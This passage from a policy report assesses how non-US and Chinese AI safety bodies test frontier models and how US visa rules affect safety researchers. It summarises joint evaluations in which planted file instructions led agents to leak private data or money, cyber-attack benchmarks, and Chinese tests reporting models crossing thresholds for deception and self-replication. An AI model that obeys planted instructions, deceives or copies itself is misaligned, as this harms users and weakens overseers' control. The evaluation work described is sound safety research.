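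Japanese law does little to help J-AISI gain access to developers' systems. Under the AI Promotion Act, which took full effect on 1 September 2025, companies are expected to cooperate with the government but face no penalties if they refuse. J-AISI supports government investigations under the Act into harms such as deepfakes. It also signed a memorandum with Anthropic in October 2025 on sharing evaluation methods, developing benchmarks and exchanging views on AI trends. The Cabinet Office's summary does not mention access before release, although the office hopes J-AISI will test new products from companies that sign such agreements.

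Japan got access to one restricted American model, Claude Mythos. In May 2026 the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told Japan's finance minister that the Japanese government and companies would receive it within two weeks, according to Adnkronos' *Japan Seen Obtaining Access to Mythos AI Model Soon* (2026). Asia News Network's *Japan given access to Anthropic’s Mythos to boost cyber defence* (2026) reported that the government and some banks had it by early June. They wanted to use it to find weaknesses in Japanese systems rather than to test the model itself for dangers. Since the news came from the US Treasury, Japan seems to depend on Washington for such access much as Britain does.

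The arrival of Mythos-class models also changed Japanese policy. In June 2026, about six months after adopting its AI plan, the government drafted a revision that proposed closer cooperation with foreign agencies and developers, according to Japan Herald's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks*. Takaichi repeated the call for joint work on risk evaluation at a French-hosted meeting in November. But Japan declined to sign the meeting's final document because it did not yet want to commit to a particular approach, the Arabic news site elbalad.news reported.

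### South Korea, Singapore and Canada

South Korea opened its institute in November 2024 at the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a public laboratory. It has a firmer legal basis than the American centre because the country's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, allows the science minister to run an AI safety institute. The Act also requires developers of the most powerful systems to assess and reduce risks. A future government could still cut the institute's budget, but renaming the institute would not remove its legal basis. Parliament passed the Act in December 2024, before Trump returned to office, so it was not a response to American policy.

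South Korea has also moved closer to the United States since then. According to the Cabinet Office, the United States signed memoranda with Japan and South Korea that include work on industry standards. The agreements may help their institutes learn from unpublished American tests, but they also give both governments a reason not to publish results that embarrass American companies.

Singapore's institute, based at the Digital Trust Centre of Nanyang Technological University, has had the most influence on how the Network tests models. It runs Moonshot, an open-source testing toolkit, and led much of the Network's joint testing. Singapore also holds a red teaming challenge, which J-AISI attended in January 2026 with Japanese security companies. UK AISI reported that the institute's essay for the Network's 2026 meeting in Seoul discussed how to test a complete AI system in realistic conditions,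 rather than the model alone. Testing complete systems suits a country that mainly uses AI built elsewhere, because a bank or hospital there needs to know whether its own system is safe.

Singapore also helped researchers from rival countries agree on what to study. In April 2025 it hosted a conference that led to the *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which includes contributions from American and Chinese researchers. The consensus divides the field into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling systems after deployment. A shared agenda makes it easier for a laboratory in one country to continue research that another has dropped. But the agenda doesn't provide staff or models, and the conference took place before the American mandate changed.

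Canada launched its institute in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years, an average of C$10 million a year, which is less than the American centre receives. The institute is within the industry ministry. CIFAR, a Canadian research charity, runs its funding for academics, while the National Research Council carries out projects for the government. This arrangement can support good research without a large permanent team, but researchers on university grants cannot easily drop their work to examine a model two weeks before its release.

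Canada's institute survived the change of prime minister from Justin Trudeau to Mark Carney in March 2025. That July it joined Britain's international fund for alignment research, and in 2026 it published an essay on what evaluators should disclose. The essay recommended explaining a test's purpose and methods but withholding details that could help someone build a weapon or let developers train a model on the test. This advice is useful to any institute that wants to publish more than the American centre does, but the Canadian institute has not replaced the centre's assessments.

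### The joint testing exercises

The Network's joint exercises are the best evidence of what these institutes can do. The American institute helped lead the first, in November 2024. The reports on the next two list nine participants, not including the United States, so the other members could continue the programme without American testers. However, the exercises were meant to improve methods, and their results did not replace assessments of new models.

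The second exercise, in February 2025, examined whether safeguards work equally well in different languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how Singapore tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. A full set had 699 prompts on privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and attempts to bypass safeguards. Singapore produced more than 6,000 translated prompts with help from the other institutes.

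Another AI model judged whether each answer was acceptable, and people who knew the language checked its judgments. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker outside English, though results in every language were within about 10 to 15 per cent of the English result. Protection against attempts to bypass safeguards was weakest. In some languages, including Malay and Kiswahili, the models sometimes gave a warning and then provided part of the harmful instructions, which a tester who looked only for a warning would have missed.

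The researchers caution that most results come from a single run and that most languages had few annotators. Literal translations also left English names in some prompts, which made the prompts less natural. Australia and Japan ran their own versions in Mandarin and Japanese to see whether a different computing environment changed the results. This is a useful step towards countries being able to take over one another's tests.

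A third exercise, in July 2025, covered AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* that Singapore led tests of fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and that Britain led tests of cyber abilities.

For the fraud and leak tests, Singapore gave two agents 156 tasks in each of nine languages. The languages were the same as before except that Hindi replaced Cantonese and Malay. Some tasks asked directly for something harmful, such as finding a fake passport. In others, a harmless task led the agent to a file containing a hidden instruction to send out private data or money. A few were ambiguous, such as a request to send information to someone who shared a name with other people. All the tools were simulated.

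One agent used a larger closed model and the other a smaller open-weight one. The researchers chose them for variety and because both could call tools. Released models can call tools, so the exercise did not require early access to a developer's next model.

| | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Average rate of safe behaviour | about 46% | about 23% |
| Range across languages | about 33–57% | about 14–35% |

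The two agents did much worse than the chat models in the previous exercise. But the figures exaggerate how dangerous the agents were, because refusing a harmless task counted as a failure, as did being unable to complete some ambiguous tasks. The sample was also small. If the tasks were independent, a 46 per cent result from 156 of them would have a margin of error of about 8 percentage points either way, enough to hide many differences between languages.

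AI judges were a poor substitute for people in this work. One judge disagreed with human annotators in 15 to 36 per cent of cases, depending on the language, and the other in 23 to 41 per cent. Some of the largest gaps were in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. In one case the judges classified a request to transfer money out of stolen accounts as harmless. Institutes with speakers of less widely tested languages therefore provide human judgement that a larger American budget for automated tests would not.

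France and South Korea added their own experiments. France tried simpler instructions for the AI judge. South Korea tested six open-weight models and found that larger ones generally behaved more safely, with one exception in the fraud tests that may have come from a judge's mistakes. It also varied the closed model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its answers, and found no significant effect. These experiments show that the South Korean institute can run models itself and question its own results.

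In the cyber strand, the British institute, the EU AI Office and Australia tested two open-source models on 119 hacking and programming tasks, usually giving each model ten attempts per task. Canada, Kenya and South Korea helped analyse the results. The choice of task set affected the success rate far more than rewording the agent's instructions or removing one of its tools. One model reached its text limit on about 81 per cent of its failed attempts at the harder tasks, but doubling the limit barely helped.

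Extra attempts reduced the uncertainty until about the fifth, but later ones helped little, so a small institute could halve its computing costs without losing much accuracy. A five-attempt limit would still need checking on newer models, which may make better use of extra time.

The exercise still drew on American work, though no Americans took part. The testers used the US centre's public version of Cybench, a set of 40 difficult hacking tasks. The best-practice document that the Network completed in 2026 also builds on American guidance. Washington can hardly take back code and guidance that other institutes have already copied, though it could withdraw early access to a model.

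### Australia, India and Kenya

Australia had no safety institute when the Network first met and did not announce one until November 2025. By then, Australian researchers had already run their own Mandarin tests and joined the British institute and the EU AI Office in running the cyber tests. Australia could therefore plausibly repeat an existing cyber test, though the exercise does not show that it could design a new one.

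India announced a safety institute in January 2025, organised as a central hub with partner universities and research bodies. India is not a member of the Network and did not take part in the joint exercises. The tests in Hindi and Telugu relied on expertise in other countries' institutes. India hosted the AI Impact Summit in February 2026, where the Network held its fifth meeting, so up to that point its main contribution to the members' joint work was as a host.

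Kenya's case shows how a country can take part in testing without being able to carry on alone. In the second exercise, Kenyan researchers annotated the Kiswahili answers and wrote the analysis. They did not choose the models or measures, and there is no record that they had direct access to the models, according to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026). The paper classifies the arrangement as "extractive collaboration". Kenya had a larger role in the next exercise, writing ten fraud tasks and their tools, but Singapore still ran the models.

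### Who could test an unreleased model

The joint exercises used released models or open weights, so they cannot prove that any of these institutes could test a frontier model before its release. They do give some idea of what each institute could do if a developer agreed to give it early access.

| Country | Main contribution so far | Likely role with access to an unreleased model |
|---|---|---|
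| Singapore | Led two multilingual exercises, runs Moonshot | Lead tests of languages, fraud and leaks |
| South Korea | Experiments on model size and settings | Run established tests and check results |
| Australia | Cyber tests, independent Mandarin tests | Repeat established cyber tests |
| Japan | Company guides, a free tool, language work | Limited now, potentially broad by 2028 |
| Canada | Funding for research, analysis, advice on disclosure | Contribute methods and specialist researchers |
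| Kenya | Kiswahili expertise and fraud tasks | Cover languages and harms that others miss |
| India | University hub, host of the 2026 summit | Mainly coordinate |

Singapore is the strongest backup for multilingual tests, a role it had before the American centre stopped publishing. None of the seven has yet demonstrated work on biological weapons or sophisticated cyberattacks comparable to the British institute's. A donor or government that wants another full testing body would probably do best to help Japan recruit experienced testers, since Japan already has the money and a political commitment to expand.

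The smaller institutes can still strengthen a British test. Singapore could check whether safeguards fail in Malay, for example, while Australia repeats part of the cyber work. But they would all need the developer's permission to test a closed model, which Washington could block.

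## Whether Chinese AI safety bodies add protection

China has its own developers of frontier models, and its government is unlikely to give up safety work because an American president has done so. In theory, adding Chinese bodies is therefore the best available way to diversify. In the earlier example of three bodies exposed to a common shock, the chance that all of them fail is 20.2 per cent. Adding a fourth body with an independent 30 per cent risk of failure would lower the chance that all fail to about 6 per cent.

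The calculation assumes that other countries can use the fourth body's work. If the chance of that were only one in four, the chance of having no usable body left would be about 17 per cent, and most of the gain would disappear.

### Who controls the Chinese bodies and what they publish

China has no single counterpart to the British institute. The China AI Safety and Development Association, which launched in February 2025, is a network of existing institutions, including Tsinghua University and Shanghai AI Laboratory. It mainly represents them abroad, while the members do technical work under their own names.

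Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, tests models against a risk framework it wrote with Concordia AI, a Chinese social enterprise that describes itself as independent. The framework sets red lines for unacceptable outcomes and yellow lines for early warnings that call for stronger safeguards. The laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reports tests in seven areas of risk. No model crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research, but some reasoning models crossed the yellow line for deception or self-replication.

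Researchers at the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance (Beijing-AISI) also developed a set of frontier risk tests with the Chinese Academy of Sciences, described in *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026).

The government has more direct control over national standards. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's most powerful internet and AI regulator, guided the national AI Safety Governance Framework, according to a Carnegie Endowment commentary (2025). Two bodies under the regulator published it: TC260, which writes technical standards, and CNCERT-CC, which responds to computer emergencies. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes the first version, from September 2024, as a governance "toolbox" and not binding law. The second version came out on 15 September 2025 (Lin, 2025, *AI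 Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management*), and a third in September 2026. These documents list the risks companies should manage but contain no test results.

Chinese developers have also made voluntary promises. In December 2024, 17 companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek, Huawei and Tencent, signed commitments to red-team their models and maintain safety teams. Z.AI, which makes the GLM models, had already signed international commitments in Seoul under its earlier name, Zhipu AI. In September 2026, Concordia's newsletter, AI Safety in China, reported that Z.AI had released GLM-5.3 in stages.

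Z.AI later worked with Concordia on *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which sets out rules for open-weight models. Because developers can neither monitor nor recall such models, Tse and colleagues recommend more cautious limits before release. They left loss of control off their list of risks because they found no substantial evidence that publishing a model's parameters increases that risk. Z.AI has a commercial interest in that conclusion, though the framework keeps the earlier red lines for loss of control.

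The World AI Cooperation Organization is a diplomatic project. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, the city China suggested for its headquarters. The proposal was about cooperation on AI development and rules, and a new secretariat would not by itself create a team that can test models.

### A Chinese test of American and Chinese models

The laboratory's next round of tests is the clearest example of what a Chinese body could offer other countries. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) evaluated 13 models available by 31 January 2026, eight from Chinese companies and five from American-owned ones. The tests covered cyberattacks, manipulation, deception, uncontrolled AI research and self-replication, but the laboratory did not update its earlier biological and chemical tests.

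In the main cyber test, each model had common hacking tools and 32 simulated targets containing real, publicly known software flaws. To succeed, the model had to retrieve a hidden piece of text called a flag. Seventeen targets were single vulnerable machines. Seven were groups of machines, some of which included harmless machines that could waste the attacker's time. Five required the model to break into one machine to reach another, and three had a firewall of the kind companies use.

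Each model had up to five attempts at a target, and one successful attempt counted as success on that target. An attempt ended after 80 steps on the single machines and 150 on the rest. The overall score is a weighted average of the four groups, with weights of 0.2 for single machines, 0.3 for several machines, 0.3 for chained attacks and 0.2 for firewalls. The table gives the published scores for the ten models in this test, where 1 is complete success.

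| Model | Single machine | Several machines | Chained attack | Firewall | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.590 | 0.370 | 0.133 | 0.333 | 0.335 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.410 | 0.370 | 0.067 | 0.333 | 0.280 |
| Qwen3-max | 0.350 | 0.260 | 0.133 | 0.000 | 0.190 |
| Doubao-seed-1-8 | 0.350 | 0.260 | 0.067 | 0.000 | 0.170 |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.410 | 0.210 | 0.067 | 0.000 | 0.166 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 0.470 | 0.160 | 0.067 | 0.000 | 0.161 |
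| MiniMax-M2.1 | 0.350 | 0.050 | 0.000 | 0.333 | 0.153 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 0.290 | 0.050 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.075 |
| Kimi-K2 | 0.240 | 0.050 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.063 |
| Grok-4 | 0.060 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.012 |

Models that could exploit a flaw on a single machine often failed when they had to find the vulnerable machine among harmless ones. None completed the longest chained attack. Claude and Gemini got into the first machine but could not use it to reach the next. But within months, British testers saw newer models complete simulated attacks from start to finish, so these scores are a poor guide to the best models of late 2026.

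The write-up also has errors. Liu and colleagues state that no model got past a firewall, but their table lists one success out of three for each of three models. They call Seed-OSS the weakest model, although Kimi-K2 and Grok-4 have lower scores. The chained scores do not fit the stated method, in which a model passes or fails each of five targets and the lowest score above zero is therefore 0.2. The testers apparently gave partial credit. Removing the disputed firewall points would lower Claude's overall score to about 0.27 but would not change the order of the ten models.

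A foreign institute could check most of this, because many of the targets come from public collections and Liu and colleagues published much of their procedure. They also tested American and Chinese models in the same way, which is useful to governments that have to deal with both. But they tested models that were already available. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in mainland China, so Chinese testers cannot count on even an ordinary customer's access, and early access to an American model is much less likely.

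Chinese safety bodies are more independent of Washington when they test Chinese models. They can examine Qwen or GLM without American permission, although the United States can still restrict the chips those models run on. The Commerce Department tightened its chip rules on 16 November 2026, including those on chips in overseas data centres that Chinese customers rent, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Testing a model takes far less computing power than training one, so the restrictions are a bigger problem for Chinese developers than for testers.

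### Whether other countries could rely on the results

Shanghai AI Laboratory, Beijing-AISI and Concordia all publish technical work in English, which reduces the language barrier, and foreign specialists evidently read it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Concordia's framework and a CNCERT-CC warning about the AI agent OpenClaw alongside work by the American centre. Regulators' documents often appear first in Chinese, and many foreign readers depend on Concordia's summaries of them. If the government restricted Concordia, these readers would lose much of their information about Chinese policy, as well as an organisation that co-wrote the frameworks.

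The Chinese word *anquan* covers both safety and security, including the security of the political system. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require services to uphold "core socialist values", so a Chinese company's safety work may include stopping a model from criticising the Communist Party. A test of whether a model can copy itself means the same thing in Shanghai and London, but a general safety score may not, so a foreign reader needs to know which tests went into it.

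The main weakness of these bodies is their lack of independence. The state funds or supervises most of them and could block all their publications at once, so having several in China protects against a technical failure but not a political one. A useful test of their independence would be whether they publish results that embarrass a leading Chinese company. The cyber results of February 2026 were not such a test, because the two highest scores belonged to American models. Concordia may have come closer to publishing such results in August, when it reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold.

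### What rivals can safely share

A foreign institute that wanted to do more than read Chinese papers would have to decide what to share in return. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025), an Oxford-led study, examines this question and notes that rivals have cooperated on dangerous technology before. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites to compare ways of checking treaty compliance.

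Bucknall and colleagues looked at three ways cooperation on AI safety could backfire. First, it could make AI more capable, since some safety methods, such as training a model on human ratings of its answers, also improve performance. Second, it could reveal secrets, particularly in tests for chemical, biological or nuclear dangers, where the questions may contain sensitive knowledge. Third, a partner could do deliberate harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

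Bucknall and colleagues compared four areas of research and found two that may be particularly suitable for cooperation. These are verification mechanisms, which let each side check the other's claims about its AI, and protocols, which are agreed procedures such as a common way to run a test. They assessed the risks of cooperation but did not try to measure its benefits, so their result does not establish that work in these two areas would do the most good.

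For a country that has lost American help, the study is only partly encouraging. Chinese and British researchers could agree on how many attempts a model gets at a cyber task, or on what to disclose afterwards, without revealing much. They could hardly share their most sensitive biological tests, for which a backup is valuable but hard to build. Each side could instead test models with its own secret questions, following a common procedure, and exchange only the conclusions. That would require more trust than using a public test, because neither side could fully check the other's work.

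### Convergence, control and diplomacy

Statements by senior Chinese figures offer some evidence that Chinese and Western views are converging. Zheng Nanning, who briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025, warned at that year's World AI Conference that AI systems that improve themselves could escape human control, according to the AI Safety in China newsletter's *Special Edition*. Chinese and foreign scientists also signed a "Shanghai Consensus" at the conference, calling for red lines and for AI that is safe by design. In September 2026 the newsletter reported that China's AI regulator had also warned of the dangers of losing control of AI and of its use in biology.

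The recommendations are converging too. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) calls for testing models for dangerous capabilities before deployment, setting thresholds in advance and having a way to shut systems down, most of which a British institute could endorse. Zeng Yi of Beijing-AISI and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge led the project, and Chinese AI companies and European specialists contributed.

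Much of the same evidence can also support doubts that Chinese AI safety bodies add protection. The World Internet Conference began as a Chinese government event, and everyone in the report's writing group works for a Chinese institution or the conference itself. The group reviewed other people's tests but ran none of its own. It ranked crime, false information and failures of critical systems as the most pressing concerns, called catastrophic risks "insufficiently understood", and left out military AI. Official warnings can also serve diplomatic purposes. After the central government discussed AI and chemical weapons in a white paper, AI Safety in China suggested that the government might simply have wanted to draw attention to China's leading role in an international workshop on the subject.

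The technical tests are better evidence of real concern than the declarations, because they take skilled work and outsiders can repeat them. But running the tests does not make the testers independent, because a government that sincerely fears losing control of AI may still decide what its scientists can tell foreigners.

### The US–China dialogue

The American and Chinese governments have also begun to discuss these risks directly. After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The Chinese government called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", but the two announcements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are otherwise nearly the same. The governments would exchange views on risks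 and benefits and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. China's foreign ministry said it respected the American wording (Mint, *US-China AI hotline?*).

On 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", as quoted in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such an exchange fits the protocols that Bucknall and colleagues thought suitable for cooperation. It would be a striking change of partners, less than two months after the White House asked companies to keep new models from British testers.

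Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in the state-run Global Times, Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control. The Chinese government reported a pledge of greater cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough.

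Bessent said the next day that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement from the talks included the agreement. Neither government has explained how the agreement would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). It is unclear whether the dialogue held a separate session in November.

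The incident channel could be more useful to safety institutes. Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and that the two governments would then have to agree on which incidents to share. The World Internet Conference found that fewer than 30 per cent of the 24 countries it assessed had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses.

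Triolo thought the channel would need technical staff, who could work through existing safety institutions. This would give both governments a reason to keep those institutions open. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thought the September summit might already have achieved nearly as much as current relations allow. The channel would also stop working if Washington withdrew, because it needs both governments to take part.

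## Visas and the movement of AI safety researchers

The institutes outside the United States have replaced little of the American centre's lost work, but they could hire people who used to do it. The fourth premise of the argument for spreading institutions covers people who move as well as institutes that expand. Much of the American AI workforce comes from abroad, so American visa rules affect where the next generation of researchers trains and settles, though they don't stop anyone from leaving. Since 2025 the Trump administration has made most routes into the United States slower, more expensive or less certain, but courts have blocked several of its largest changes.

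### The routes into the United States

A foreign researcher may use several kinds of visa in the course of a career.

| Route | What it allows | Typical use in AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| F-1 student visa | Study, then up to three years of work in the same field | Doctorates and first jobs |
| J-1 exchange visa | A temporary stay for research or training | Fellowships and research visits |
| H-1B visa | Skilled work for a sponsoring employer, usually for up to six years | Jobs at companies, universities and nonprofits |
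| O-1 visa | Work for people with an outstanding record, with no annual limit | Established researchers |
| Permanent residence | Life and work without a sponsor | Long careers |

Student visas changed first. The State Department suspended student visa interviews in May 2025 and examined applicants' social media more closely when interviews resumed, according to UA.News' *New international student enrollment in the US falls 18%* (2026).

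In July 2026 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) issued a rule limiting most student and exchange visits to four years. Many doctorates take longer, so students would have had to ask for an extension and could not have appealed a refusal within the department, as National Law Review's *Court Postpones DHS Fixed-Term Admission Rule for F, J, and I Nonimmigrants* (2026) explains. A federal judge in Massachusetts struck the rule down on 16 November, according to Hindustan Times' *US court scraps Trump rule setting fixed stays for foreign students* (2026). Students can therefore still stay for as long as they meet the requirements of their course.

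A less prominent change, to the rules on internships, remains in effect. Foreign students can do internships during their degrees under the Curricular Practical Training scheme. In August 2026 the government told universities that an internship generally qualifies only if the degree programme requires one of every student, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Blocks DHS F-1, J-1 Fixed-Period Admission Rule* (2026). Few doctoral programmes in computer science require internships, so a foreign student who wants to spend a summer at a safety organisation may now have to use some of the work time allowed after graduation.

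Travel bans affect fewer researchers but are harder to get around. Since 1 January 2026 the United States has fully or partly restricted visas for citizens of 39 countries. It issues almost no visas of any kind to citizens of 19 of them, including Iran (Kessie 2026, *US names 6 categories of foreigners exempt from its full visa suspension*). Permanent residents are exempt, as are dual nationals who apply with a passport from an unrestricted country. The full ban was still in force in December, according to Owusu-Mensah (2026, *19 Countries Whose Citizens Are Banned From Entering the US in 2027*). India and China, the two largest sources of foreign students, are not among the 19. Of the 19, Iran matters most for AI because many of its engineering graduates go abroad for doctorates.

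In January 2026 the administration also stopped processing visas for permanent residence for citizens of 75 countries. A court struck this down in August, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *A Guide to Trump’s Travel Ban and Visa Pause, by Country*. But thousands of applicants were still stuck abroad in late October, Martínez-Beltrán (2026) reported in *Court ruling fails to end wait for thousands of immigrants stuck abroad*. Researchers may therefore still face long waits after a court overturns a visa restriction.

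### The $100,000 fee

On 19 September 2025 Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new H-1B petitions for workers entering from abroad. People already in the United States could still change from a student visa to an H-1B, or extend an H-1B, without paying the fee, according to Mondaq's *Presidential Proclamation Extends $100K H-1B Fee* (2026). The fee therefore barely affected a foreigner finishing a doctorate at Berkeley, but it did affect an American nonprofit that wanted to hire a tester from London who didn't qualify for an O-1.

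A large AI company can afford a $100,000 visa fee more easily than a small research group can. At $1.30 to the pound, the fee for one person is about 17 per cent of an average grant from Britain's Alignment Project.

American courts have disagreed about whether the $100,000 H-1B visa fee is legal. A court in Washington upheld it in December 2025, but on 8 June 2026 a court in Massachusetts ruled that it was a tax the president had no authority to impose, according to National Law Review's *$100,000 H-1B Fee on Hold While Government's Appeal Proceeds* (2026). In July, an appeals court refused to restore the fee while the government appealed. Trump extended the fee for a year on 18 September, and on 30 September a California court blocked the agencies from enforcing it.

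By late October the government had begun to approve some petitions without the payment, though unevenly, and had appealed the California ruling too, according to Hindustan Times' *US starts approving H-1B petitions without Trump’s $100,000 fee* (2026). However, DHS intends to collect the fee if a higher court restores it, according to National Law Review's *Federal Court Issues New Order Blocking Agency Implementation of $100,000 H-1B Fee* (2026). A small nonprofit could therefore receive a bill for $100,000 long after its new researcher has started work.

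The administration has also replaced the random lottery for H-1B visas with one that favours higher wages. Companies compete for roughly 85,000 places a year, while universities and many nonprofit research organisations are exempt from that limit. An independent safety group that doesn't qualify for the exemption now has worse odds than an AI company that pays far more. The new lottery may therefore move foreign researchers from independent groups to the companies those groups test.

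Two DHS proposals would affect people the original fee did not cover. One would charge $103,265 for H-1B petitions within the annual limit, including those for graduates already in the country. The other would charge colleges up to $100,000 for each foreign student they recommend for work after graduation, according to Higher Ed Dive's *International student enrollment fell 2.7% in 2025-26* (2026). Neither was in force in mid-November. If both took effect, the usual path from an American doctorate to an American safety job could become very expensive.

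### How much of the field depends on visas

The best figures on where researchers come from cover AI in general. MacroPolo, an American think tank, found that among leading authors at the 2022 NeurIPS conference who worked at American institutions, 37 per cent had taken their first degree in the United States and 38 per cent in China. People don't always take their first degree in their home country, but most of these researchers had probably needed an American visa at some point.

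The closest figure for AI safety comes from MATS, a programme that trains safety researchers. When recruiting for summer 2026, MATS said roughly half its fellows were international. It reports in *Advance your career in AI alignment & security* that it has had 631 participants since late 2021 and that 75 per cent of its alumni work in the field, which is up to about 470 people. If half of them are international, that is up to about 235 researchers, compared with Glass.ai's disputed estimate of 373 safety staff at four leading AI companies.

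The share of MATS fellows who are international is only a rough guide to exposure to US visa policy. It may have been different in earlier years, and some international fellows work in London or already have the right to work in the United States. MATS also seeks out people whom traditional routes miss, so it may attract more foreigners than an ordinary employer.

A visa doesn't guarantee a researcher access to the newest models, since the June 2026 export directive barred even Anthropic's foreign staff from two of them.

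### What researchers intend and what they do

In March 2025 the journal Nature asked its readers whether changes under Trump were making them consider leaving the United States. About 1,600 scientists replied, and three-quarters said yes, most often naming Europe and Canada as possible destinations. The poll covered all the sciences, and readers chose whether to answer. If those considering a move were five times as likely to reply as the rest, a true share of 37.5 per cent would be enough to produce the published 75 per cent.

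Job applications are better evidence because they take some effort. Scientists in the United States sent 32 per cent more applications for posts abroad through Nature's job board in the first quarter of 2025 than a year earlier. However, one scientist can send many applications, and most will fail. Aix-Marseille University in France received 298 applications for a programme aimed at researchers in the United States but had money for only about 20, so the number of funded posts limited how many could move there.

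The number of new foreign students at American colleges fell by 17.7 per cent in the 2025–26 academic year, and the number of foreign master's students by 22.4 per cent, according to Higher Ed Dive. In autumn 2026, 809 colleges reported a further 15 per cent fall in new foreign students. Nearly nine in ten of the colleges blamed the visa process, and 60 per cent also cited competition from other countries.

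However, the number of foreign doctoral students, who matter most for research, rose by 3.1 per cent to 158,152 in 2025–26. DHS records from October 2026 show a further 6 per cent increase in active doctoral visas, according to Yeni Şafak's *New international student enrollment in US falls 15% this fall* (2026). These figures cover all subjects, but they are evidence that foreign researchers have not abandoned the United States.

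The number of new doctoral students would be a better early warning of a decline than total doctoral enrolment, which changes slowly. If a doctorate takes five years and each year group is the same size, a 15 per cent smaller intake reduces the total by only 3 per cent in the first year. A few students delaying graduation because the job market looks risky could hide that fall.

In the autumn survey, 95 per cent of colleges also said students would probably consider other countries if the government limited work after graduation, according to UPI's *New international student enrollments in US plunge 15%* (2026). Colleges have an interest in preventing such a limit, and students who consider other countries may still choose the United States.

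MATS has seen no general fall in demand. Completed applications rose from 1,296 for one cohort to 2,210 for the next, which began in summer 2026, according to MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* The summer 2026 cohort had about 120 places. The figures do not include nationality, so the increase may have come mostly from Americans. MATS also changed its application process for that cohort.

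Experienced AI researchers seem even less likely to leave than students are to stay away. The Carnegie Endowment followed 100 leading Chinese AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019 and found that 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. They stayed through a pandemic and years of worsening relations between the United States and China. The study predates the 2026 visa rules, and it covered AI researchers in general rather than safety researchers in particular.

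### What other countries offer

Britain has the strongest combination of visas and safety jobs. Its Global Talent visa requires no job offer, only a major prize or an endorsement from a recognised body, and holders can change employers freely. At 2025 rates the application cost £766 and the health surcharge £1,035 a year, so a five-year visa cost an adult £5,941 upfront and a couple with two children about £21,000. This is far less than the American fee, but applicants must pay it themselves unless an employer helps, and a recent graduate may not have the money.

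The British government also created a £54 million Global Talent Fund in 2025 to bring in some 60 to 80 researchers across all fields. Even if a tenth of them worked on AI safety, that would be six to eight people. UK AISI and the companies' London offices can recruit more than that from abroad through their normal hiring.

The European Union's Choose Europe initiative, launched in May 2025, promised €500 million for 2025 to 2027 to attract researchers from abroad. The money is mainly for academic grants, which suit a professor who wants to start a group better than an engineer who tests models. National governments still issue the visas, and the rest of Europe has fewer established safety employers than Britain.

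Canada announced a C$1.7 billion programme in late 2025 to recruit more than 1,000 researchers, and promised a faster immigration route for people with American H-1B visas. The programme covers many fields and will be funded over more than a decade. Montreal has an advantage for safety researchers because Mila and LawZero are based there.

All these schemes take months to hire anyone. An institute that needs to resume an interrupted test next week can't wait for an academic panel to meet, so the schemes are better for building capacity before a political shock than for replacing lost capacity immediately afterwards.

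### A fellowship in two countries

MATS deals with visa problems more directly. It runs its main programme in both Berkeley and London, and *MATS Summer 2026 Fellow*, a notice advertising the programme, offers London as a fallback for anyone who cannot get an American visa. Someone whose visa application stalls in May can still begin in June. MATS also offered help with J-1 visas for autumn 2026, and it planned to use both cities again in January 2027.

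The London office is only a partial substitute. The same notice mentions only "a few" British mentors, so a fellow who ends up in London may have to work remotely with a mentor in California. American fellows in Berkeley would also need permission to enter Britain if the programme moved there. After the 12-week course, over 80 per cent of fellows continue for another 6 to 12 months, which a delayed or refused visa can also interrupt.

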